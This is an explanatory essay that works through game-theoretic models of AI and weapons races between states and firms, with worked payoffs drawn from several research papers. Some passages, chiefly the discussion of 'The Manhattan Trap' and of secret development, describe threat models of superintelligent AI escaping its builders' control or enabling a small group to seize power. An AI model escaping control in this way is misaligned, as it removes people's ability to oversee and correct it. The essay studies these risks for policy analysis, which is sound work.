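| | Second state restrains | Second state builds |
|---|---|---|
| First state restrains | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |
| First state builds | 4, −10 | −2, −2 |

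If both states hold back, nothing changes. If only one builds, it gains a lead worth 4, and the other loses 10 because its rival can now threaten or attack it. If both build, neither gets ahead, and both have spent money and made the world more dangerous.

Each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. A state that builds gets 4 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −2 instead of −10 if its rival builds. Both states therefore build and get −2 each, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

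The prisoner's dilemma is a fair model of a weapon that harms only the other side, and autonomous weapons come fairly close to that. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios about AI safety, also uses it for two rival states whose drones can kill without human confirmation. The scenario's payoffs are assumed, however, so they are not evidence of what defence ministers think. Payoffs also vary from weapon to weapon. For blinding lasers, the gain from being the only side to have them was probably close to zero, which would explain why the great powers gave them up so easily.

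### A disaster that hits both states

Now suppose each project has a 10 per cent chance (q = 0.1) of causing a disaster in which each state loses an amount L, whichever state caused it. Suppose also that the two projects fail independently and that a second disaster would do no further damage. A second project then raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 19 per cent, because the chance that both projects turn out safe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

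The table shows what one state can expect in each situation.

| | Payoff | L = 20 | L = 60 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 4 − 0.1L | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| It restrains alone | −10 − 0.1L | −12 | −16 | −20 |
| Both build | −2 − 0.19L | −5.8 | −13.4 | −21 |

When L is 20, a state still does better by building, whether the other state holds back (2 rather than 0) or builds (−5.8 rather than −12). The states remain in a prisoner's dilemma and are worse off than before, because they still race and now also risk a disaster.

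When L is 60, a state that builds while its rival holds back gets −2, so it would rather hold back too and has no reason to break an agreement that its rival is keeping. But a state that expects its rival to build will also build, because building gives it −13.4 and holding back gives it −16. This is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. Both states may hold back or both may build, depending on what each expects the other to do.

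When L is 100, a state does slightly better by holding back even if its rival builds (−20 against −21), so neither state needs to trust the other.

The game changes at two values of L. Building alone stops being attractive when L passes 40, because its payoff, 4 − 0.1L, falls below zero. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that builds when L passes about 89, because −10 − 0.1L is then greater than −2 − 0.19L. Below 40 the states face a prisoner's dilemma, between 40 and 89 a trust dilemma, and above 89 each does better by holding back whatever the other does.

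A trust dilemma with L just above the threshold of 40 is almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. At L = 45, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 89 per cent likely to do the same. The required likelihood falls to 57 per cent at L = 60 and 17 per cent at L = 80.

The lower threshold doesn't depend on how badly a state fears falling behind. If restraining alone meant a loss of 50 instead of 10, building alone would still stop being worthwhile at L = 40. But at L = 60, the state would need to be 96 per cent sure that its rival would show restraint, instead of 57 per cent. So fear of falling behind can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the necessary trust almost unattainable.

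A philosophy teacher makes the same point about the threshold in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. In the post's model, a state that builds alone either wins or suffers the disaster. With a 10 per cent risk of disaster, the trust dilemma begins when the disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good. The ratio in the game above is 10 because a state that suffers the disaster there still gets the lead. With a 1 per cent risk, the post's ratio rises to 99.

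The post treats 9 as a cautious figure for anyone who thinks the disaster could be human extinction. One reader objected that a leader might also put an enormous value on winning, for example because he expected superintelligence to save him from dying of old age. A large L has less effect if the 4 for winning grows with it.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found a similar turning point with a different model. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a normal and a hurried programme, and the model assumes that exactly one of them will succeed. Cooperation becomes more stable once the expected harm from hurrying exceeds the advantage of being first, though both countries may still hurry. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026),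 also from RAND, finds that adding such risks to a model of the race could make cooperation possible. The results agree partly because the models are built in similar ways, so they are better evidence that the reasoning is sound than that governments follow it.

### If one project is as dangerous as two

The upper threshold is less robust than the lower one. It exists only because the second project raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 19 per cent, so a state can still make itself safer by holding back after its rival has started. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, which is about AI systems that each design a better successor, the game theorist Conitzer (2026) examines what happens if the second project adds no danger.

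In his game a builder gains 1, and each project does expected damage r to both sides. If the damage from two projects adds up, then r = 3/4 gives a prisoner's dilemma and r = 3/2 makes holding back the best choice whatever the other side does. No value of r between these gives a trust dilemma, because building is worth 1 whether or not the other side builds. In the game above, building is worth 4 against a rival that holds back and 8 against one that builds (the difference between −10 and −2), so a trust dilemma arises when the expected damage added by building is between 4 and 8.

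Conitzer then assumes that such projects are either all safe or all ruinous, and that nobody knows which. With r = 3/2, his players now face a trust dilemma. He compares them to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if he lived there alone. But if one lights candles every evening, the other gains nothing by going without, since a flammable house will burn down anyway.

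The same assumption removes the upper threshold from the invented game. Against a rival that builds, holding back now gives −10 − 0.1L and building gives −2 − 0.1L. The expected loss from the disaster is the same either way, so building is better by 8 however large L is. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result for a race already under way.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two versions. In the invented game, the upper threshold is 8 divided by the extra chance of disaster that the second project brings. The threshold is 89 if the project adds nine percentage points and 800 if it adds one. Two laboratories that train similar systems in similar ways would probably share many flaws, which suggests that the added risk is fairly small. But each laboratory can also make its own careless mistakes, and the system that comes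 second may be able to cause a disaster too. The size of the added risk is hard to settle before anyone has built such systems.

A very dangerous technology gives a state good reason to hold back if its rival does too, but it may give the state hardly any reason to hold back alone. People easily confuse these two claims.

Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both tenants light candles. His best explanation is habit. Perhaps the tenants had always used tiny candles that did no harm, and then one day the shops sold only large ones. States and companies have likewise grown used to everyone pushing ahead with AI, and each expects the others to continue.

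### Stigma as a cost to the builder

The same game can model humanitarian pressure. Suppose there is no shared disaster, but campaigners have made a weapon so shameful that any state that builds it loses m from its payoff, through criticism at home, lost contracts or strained alliances. Building alone is then worth 4 − m, and if both states build, each gets −2 − m. A state that holds back while the other builds still gets −10.

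If m is below 4, the states stay in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 4 and 8 they face a trust dilemma, and above 8 each holds back whatever the other does. A stigma of 6 and a shared disaster of 60 both reduce the value of building alone from 4 to −2, so a minister who saw only that value couldn't tell which one caused the drop.

They have different sources, though. Campaigners have to create m and then keep it high, which took years of work for landmines. Even then, a new threat can outweigh it. In the game's terms, Finland left the mine ban because the loss from restraining alone had grown.

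A badly designed AI system would be just as dangerous if nobody had ever heard of the problem, but the danger affects a government's choice only if the government believes in it. A government that puts q at 1 per cent instead of 10 would prefer mutual restraint to building alone only if L exceeded 400. People who want cooperation on AI therefore still have to persuade governments, but of a fact rather than a moral standard. New evidence could make that much easier or harder.

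Stigma falls only on the state that builds the stigmatised weapon, whereas a project that could cause a shared disaster also endangers the other state. With L at 60, a rival's project lowers the restrained state's payoff by an extra 6. Each state therefore has a direct interest in how safe the other's project is.

Each state has this interest in its rival's safety even when the danger is too small to stop a race. With L at 20, both states build. If one then cut its own risk from 10 per cent to 5, the total risk would fall from 19 per cent to 14.5, and the other state would be better off by 0.9. The other state would be willing to share a safety technique if it lost less than 0.9 by doing so. A shared danger can therefore lead to risk-reduction measures at a much lower level than is needed for restraint. Stigma does not have this effect, because a state gains nothing by making its rival's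 weapon less shameful.

Better safety techniques can also weaken the case for restraint. Suppose L is 60 and both states learn to halve their risk to 5 per cent. Building alone now yields 4 − 3 = 1, which is better than 0, so the trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. States that would have raced anyway still benefit, because each now expects about −7.9 instead of −13.4, but states that would have held back are worse off.

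### A model of the race to superintelligence

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this kind of reasoning to superintelligence in more detail. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities determine what they prefer:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. It is zero when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
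- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. At C = 2, the disaster is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes it harder to predict the winner from the gap.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the AI it has built. A state that pauses and wins takes no such risk, but racing improves a state's chance of coming first. They base the 15 per cent figure loosely on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

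The four quantities determine which of four situations the states are in. In "Safe Harmony" both pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to. In "Subversion" the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it.

Suppose two states are evenly matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. The speed gained by racing is B = 0.15/σ = 1.5, so a state that races alone wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−B), or about 82 per cent. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is lower than the payoff from pausing when C is above about 1.6.

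For level states, the formulas in the paper's appendix reduce to these:

Pause if the rival pauses, when C is above (W/0.15) × (1 − e^−B)/2 − 1.

Pause even if the rival races, when C is above (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1)/2 − 1.

| Level states with a 15 per cent risk from racing | Both race when C is below | Each pauses regardless when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
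| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The trust dilemma lies between the two thresholds. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a less severe disaster is enough to make pausing attractive, because the loser still gets something. Greater uncertainty has a larger effect on the upper threshold. Roussel and colleagues say this is because neither side can be sure of winning a sprint. For level states, though, σ affects the result only by reducing the speed gained from racing. At σ = 0.2, a state that races alone wins 68 per cent of the time instead of 82. The result therefore supports the plainer conclusion that states have less reason to race when racing doesn't help them much.

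The situation changes if one state is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. With C at 2, the leader prefers to pause whatever the other does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The state behind can raise its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent by racing, so it races. It prefers to pause only if C rises above about 3.6. A leader's restraint therefore doesn't stop the other state from racing if that state fears the disaster only moderately and badly wants to catch up.

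The figure of 1.6 depends on what a pause means in the model. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but slowly and with perfect safety. Each state gives up speed and keeps its even chance of winning, so the pause is closer to an agreement to develop carefully than to a ban. For a pause of this kind, the thresholds look encouragingly low, since the loss of human control over the future would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as a victory would be good.

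If a pause meant that nobody built superintelligence, a state that broke the agreement would be sure to build it first, and its payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15C. It would keep the agreement only if it valued the status quo more than that. If it valued the status quo at half a safe victory, C would have to exceed about 2.3; at a quarter, C would have to exceed 4. Many people would still consider the disaster much worse than that, but a government in decline, or one that expects to lose a conventional rivalry, might value the status quo at very little.

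Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other limits of their model. The states choose once and can't react to each other as the race goes on. Both know C and agree on it. The model has only two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would shrink the range in which pausing is rational. The race ends as soon as one state succeeds, although in reality a loser might go on to build a dangerous system of its own. Treating each country as a single actor also leaves out elections, ministries and companies.

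Assuming that a pause is completely safe makes pausing look better than it is, since careful developers can fail too. The 15 per cent figure also sets both the danger of racing and the speed that racing brings. At 5 per cent, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds move to about 2.9 and 5.2. The lower threshold rises less than one might expect because a safer race is also slower.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Anyone can check the algebra, so the affiliation is mainly a reason to question the assumptions, especially the assumption that a pause is perfectly safe.

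### The claim that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for a trust dilemma mostly in words. They address people who support a US race for superintelligence, and for the sake of argument they accept two of these supporters' beliefs. The first is that whichever state builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage that can overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons, and the second is that states care above all about their own survival. They then argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should fear the race.

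The argument starts with the danger of war. A rival that expected its nuclear deterrent to become useless might attack the data centres and chip factories before the leading state finished its AI project. The leading state could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project that enormous would be hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they thought they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

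The next danger is loss of control, because a system able to defeat every army would also threaten its own builder if it escaped. On this view, seeking such a military advantage also makes escape more likely. A decisive lead requires very fast progress, since slower progress would let other states keep up, and fast progress leaves little time to find out whether methods of control still work.

The few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country as easily as a foreign one, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in America.

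Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it trusted the other not to. They also give an example of how easily this restraint can fail. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also regards Chinese control as no better than human extinction. The United States then faces a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome if it builds and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, so it builds.

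In that example, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too. The size of the catastrophe makes no difference, because a state that cares only about survival counts defeat and extinction as equally bad and compares only their probabilities. This weakens the argument that a worse disaster makes cooperation easier. That argument relies on states' concern for survival to make them cautious, but the same concern also makes them fear defeat.

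Katzke and Futerman claim that checks on compliance could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. That is true of the payoffs they use to illustrate the trust dilemma, where mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, building alone 2, building together 1 and restraining alone 0. A state with those payoffs needs to be only 11 per cent confident that its rival will also show restraint. The gap between 11 and 90 per cent comes entirely from how bad it is to be left behind, which the people they want to convince think is very bad.

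The more dangerous a state's own AI project is, the less sure it needs to be that a rival will cooperate. If war, loss of control and domestic takeover together gave an American project a 40 per cent chance of ending in ruin, the United States would need to be only 60 per cent sure that China would cooperate. But how much the danger of takeover matters depends on who is deciding. American voters would lose if a small group seized power, but a leader who expected to belong to that group might not object. A government that is already unaccountable also has less to fear from a takeover.

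The argument is also limited by its assumption that states believe AI will bring a decisive advantage. A government may want to lead in AI for economic growth, or for better logistics and cyber weapons, without expecting to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Its rivals would then not have that reason to bomb its data centres. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged in 2024 that most American policymakers wanted a general technological lead and were not racing for superintelligence in particular.

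One proposal is a treaty that covers only superintelligence. Its proponents argue that inspectors could hardly tell military AI from civilian AI, and that trying to would expose too many secrets. A superintelligence project, by contrast, would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. They admit that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

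### The argument that the prize is smaller than it looks

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) first assume the same decisive advantage and later question it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of thinking. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. They warn that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

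| | Starting point | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting the prize | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A state holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first change reflects the dangers of a race. They list loss of control, deliberate misuse, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller disruptions and a gradual handover of decisions to machines. A purely technical fix would address only loss of control. The other dangers require laws, negotiations and institutional changes, which are slow. They also point out that much safety research consists of finding out when a system has become too dangerous to release. That knowledge is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

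The second change comes from doubts about how much a state would gain by leading in AI. A small lead may not let one state dominate another. That may take a very large lead, which is hard to keep when rivals can steal the finished system or sabotage the data centre. Factories also take time to turn better designs into weapons.

After these two changes, the states are still not in a trust dilemma. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better than holding back if the rival races. A cautious state would therefore race, because it can't do worse that way and may do better. The last change creates the trust dilemma by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The extra 2 represents the benefits of working together, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war. Counting these benefits is reasonable, but the states get them only if they manage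 to cooperate, which is in doubt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case. They subtract the danger only when both states race, but a reckless project threatens its builder even if nobody else is racing. If they had subtracted any amount from the payoff of 3 for racing alone, the third column would be a trust dilemma without any assumption about how well cooperation would go. The invented game with L works this way.

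Their doubts about what the winner of an AI race would gain are in tension with *The Manhattan Trap*. If AI can't deliver decisive military power, rivals have less reason to start a preventive war, and an escaped system may be easier to contain. Advocates of racing still have a problem, because a decisive advantage would make the race extremely dangerous, while a lesser one would make winning less valuable than they claim. They can avoid this problem only by expecting a lead that is large enough to be worth having but too small to provoke a war or produce an uncontrollable system. Many officials probably expect such a lead, and neither paper gives them much reason to stop expecting it.

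Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider this case unrealistic, because no government is bound to race and because racing makes a rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they judged that the United States and China were not yet truly racing for AGI, since governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. Their advice depends on that judgment. In a trust dilemma, a government that becomes convinced its rival has started racing has good reason to race too, even if it is mistaken.

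## Why states may race despite a shared danger

The United States made a mistake of this kind during the Second World War. Its physicists raced to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first, but German scientists were far from succeeding. In 1942 one of the physicists, Edward Teller, realised that a nuclear explosion might conceivably ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the team calculated this was improbable, but that Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

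Fear of Germany doesn't fully explain the physicists' decision to go ahead, because the calculation gave them a separate reason. But that fear helped start the project, which continued after Germany was no longer a rival.

States can end up racing even when they judge each other correctly. In the simple games above, each state chose once between building and holding back. In reality, a state can speed up or slow down, watch its rival, and respond.

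### How fast to go

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow down enough for safety research to keep up. He called this pacing the frontier. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies would slow down like this out of self-interest.

In the model, each of two firms can pause, race at full speed or choose any speed in between, and can change speed at any time. The capability frontier is the more advanced firm's capability level. The safety threshold is the highest level that safety research can currently handle, and it rises at a steady fraction, g, of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms face a constant yearly risk, called the hazard, λ, of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

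A firm's progress at full speed raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β a year. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, discount future profits at a rate r, and face the same hazard however far above the threshold they go. For each dollar of current yearly profit, racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) and pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

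λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.1, profits grow by 10 per cent a year in a race and 5 per cent at the safe pace. Both firms then do better at the safe pace if the hazard is at least 5 per cent a year. If the hazard rises as the firms move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a single "effective" rate.

At the same 5 per cent, pacing also becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by abandoning it alone. A firm that speeds up can't pull ahead, because its rival sees this and speeds up too. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races could slow to the safe pace for a while. Each year at that pace would spare it a hazard of λ but cost it about (1 − g)α of its future profits, so it keeps racing if λ is below the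 cutoff. A firm level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival would still advance the frontier.

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the higher cutoff is 15 per cent.

| Yearly hazard above the safety threshold | What the firms may do |
|---|---|
| Below 5 per cent | Race |
| 5 to 15 per cent | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 15 per cent | Pace; always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

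At a hazard of 8 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent, both firms may race even though pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing only 7.7 times.

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the more each firm's progress harms the other, the wider the range of hazards at which both may keep racing even though both would be better off pacing. If β were 0.29 instead of 0.2, pacing would be better for both firms at a hazard of only 0.5 per cent, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 15 per cent. Pacing becomes better at such a low hazard because firms that harm each other this much gain little from a race that neither wins.

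This matters for governments because they often treat a rival's gain as their own loss. The players in Fudenberg and Koh's model are firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, the only cost of a disaster is lost profits. A government that also counted its citizens' deaths would have more reason to pace itself, but it might also value a military lead in a way that a rate of profit growth can't represent.

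Faster safety research helps. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6 per cent, because firms give up less by keeping to the safe pace. But a technique that only lowered the hazard for firms above the threshold would make racing more attractive, as in the simple game. Safety research also can't stop the race once the frontier is well above the threshold. Both firms then race even when they would have kept to the safe pace earlier, because existing systems stay dangerous during a pause and safety research would take too long to catch up.

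### Racing in secret

Companies use their best systems internally before they release them, and a military project might never release its systems. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between the time a firm develops a capability and the time its rival sees it. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race for that long without provoking a response, and it builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on.

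Under their formula and the invented figures above, pacing can survive a delay of up to about one year at a hazard of 6 per cent and about three years at 8 per cent. Above 15 per cent, pacing survives any delay because no lead is worth the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Inspectors could do the same for states, if the states let them in. The model probably understates the problem of secrecy, because a hidden system in the model creates no risk until the firm deploys it, whereas a real one might escape from the laboratory first. Both firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold lies, which no real AI developer does.

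A threat to race if the other country does is useful only if there is still time to carry it out. In game theory, two players can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly with no known last round, because each can punish cheating later. But a race to AGI may end suddenly, and if one country cheats and succeeds straight away, the other has no chance to punish it.

Abraham and colleagues include this problem in their model of two countries. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either has hurried, both pay a cost c. A country that develops at the normal speed against a hurrying rival has a chance x of coming first, which is less than half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

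(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16. Each country then hurries whatever the other does if c is below 16, but prefers the normal speed if c is above 16 and the other country also goes at the normal speed. If its rival is hurrying, a country does better by hurrying too, however large c is, because in the model one hurried programme is as dangerous as two. Conitzer's tenants face the same problem.

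They then let the contest run for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect returns from the AI they have so far. C is the return to each country when both develop normally, and F is the return to a country that hurries alone. For countries that fix their speed at the start, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

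Suppose c is 10, so that hurrying offers a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. The normal speed then has to bring in about 0.7 more per round than hurrying alone if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 6 more if the chance is 50 per cent. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer, at least when c is below 16.

The normal speed may not bring in more than hurrying does. A country that hurries may get better products and weapons sooner, which would make F larger than C. If F is larger by 1 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving per round, restraint is stable only if c exceeds 25. When F is larger, a distant AGI makes cooperation harder, because the country that hurries collects its extra returns for longer.

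Countries can restrain themselves more easily when they can retaliate against each other. If AGI is far enough off, two such countries can sustain restraint as long as both gain more in the meantime by developing normally than they would if both hurried. Each must be able to see what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues put much of their hope in verification.

### Knowing where the rival stands

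Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that more information about a rival could make an AI race more dangerous.

Each team in the model has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on talent and resources rather than on cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

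Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Its own capability | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Every team's capability | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

When the teams are fully informed, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. Two teams that know they are exactly tied take no precautions. Lowering enmity to e = 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster for two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 per cent.

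In this model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck and define decisiveness as how reliably a small advantage produces a win. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners helps little when the outcome is mostly chance.

Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. In one example with high enmity, it does so when decisiveness is below 6, because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less hard. Above 6, where luck matters less, public knowledge makes the race more dangerous. At 6, a state that is ahead by a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all precautions wins about 65 per cent of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. Much progress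 in frontier AI has come from training similar systems with more computing power, so openness about capabilities may make an AI race more dangerous.

The paper uses the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take, and they began spending enormous sums. The change fits the model, but the United States was also at war by then, and that alone was enough reason to hurry and keep secrets.

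Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the race to build intercontinental missiles as evidence that states race harder when capabilities are secret and they think they are behind. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The first years of the buildup fit the secrecy explanation well, but the United States built most of its missiles after it knew that it was ahead, so secrecy can't explain the whole race.

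They also consider the case where the loser's project can cause a disaster too. If each side contributes equally to overall safety, a state bears all the lost speed from its own caution, but that caution affects only half the danger. Each state therefore does less about the danger, even though it is more widely shared. In the version where no state knows any state's capability, with enmity at 0.9, states that were already cutting corners choose only 55 per cent of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

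These findings about openness seem to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's, in which secrecy is the problem, but players in the two models can do different things with what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions once, so they can use news that a rival is close only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, so they can use the same news to enforce a slower pace. Openness therefore helps states that have an agreement to police, but a government that reveals how advanced its systems are before agreeing on any limits could make its rival hurry.

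### When safer technology makes states less careful

A safety improvement can have a similar perverse effect, even for a government that isn't worried about being cheated. Suppose the government can deploy a cautious version of a technology with a 2 per cent chance of disaster, or a powerful version that is worth 4 more but has a 10 per cent chance. The government would lose 60 in a disaster. The powerful version adds an expected loss of 4.8, which is more than the extra 4 it provides, so the government chooses the cautious one. Engineers then halve the danger of the powerful version to 5 per cent. The added loss falls to 1.8, the government switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 2 per cent to 5. Everyone is safer than before only if the engineers get the powerful version's risk below 2 per cent.

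*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that risk compensation, or taking more risks because a technology is safer, can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when rivals aren't yet using them. An improvement still helps if rivals already use the riskiest version. This is a reason to be careful about which safety techniques to share and when, but hardly a reason to stop inventing them.

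Stafford and colleagues also ask whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable state that is slightly behind a bitter enemy may gamble, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. In that case, the shared danger falls if the trailing state catches up. This complicates the common advice to keep a rival as far behind as possible. A lead large enough to make the rival give up is safer than a small one that leaves it desperate, but a government may have to pass through the dangerous small lead to reach the larger one.

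In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a possible way to avoid a race. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and checks that they aren't making bombs. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is the right size. It would also be hard to decide which AI discoveries a leader could safely share, since a method for training a better medical assistant may well also produce an AI that is better at hacking.

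### The belief that one's own project is safer

A government may join a race even if it cares only about avoiding disaster. The usual argument, as *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarizes it, is that "if we don't build it, then they will", and that it would be worse if they did.

Suppose a rival will build superintelligence unless stopped, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Another state could build it first with a 2 per cent risk and then stop the rival. Racing would lower the total risk from 20 per cent to 2, so a government that believed these numbers and held back would make everyone less safe, including its own people.

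Uncertainty about whether the rival will build, or whether being first would stop it, isn't enough to defeat the argument for racing. If being first would certainly stop the rival, racing lowers the danger as long as the rival is more than 10 per cent likely to build. If the rival is certain to build, a first mover needs only about an 8 per cent chance of stopping it.

But these calculations treat the rival's plans as fixed, when the rival is probably watching and may react to what the first state does. The rival might have a 30 per cent chance of building if the first state holds back and a 90 per cent chance if that state races. If racing gave the first state an even chance of stopping the rival, holding back would leave a danger of 6 per cent, and racing would raise it to nearly 11 per cent.

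The 2 per cent figure also assumes that racing does not add to the risk. A developer with unlimited time to test its system might have a 2 per cent risk, but one that has to finish before a close rival will skip some of those tests. If hurrying raised its risk to 10 per cent, the total danger in the example would be about 18 per cent, three times as much as if it had held back.

Governments find it hard to assess their own risk honestly, because each tends to trust its own engineers and know little about the other's. Suppose each believes its own project has a 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe and the other's has a 20 per cent risk, when the real figure for both is 11 per cent. Each races to protect the world from the other. The winner thinks it has cut the danger from 20 per cent to 2, but there would have been no danger if both had held back. Outside evaluators could correct some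 of these misjudgements, but they would need access to both projects to compare them.

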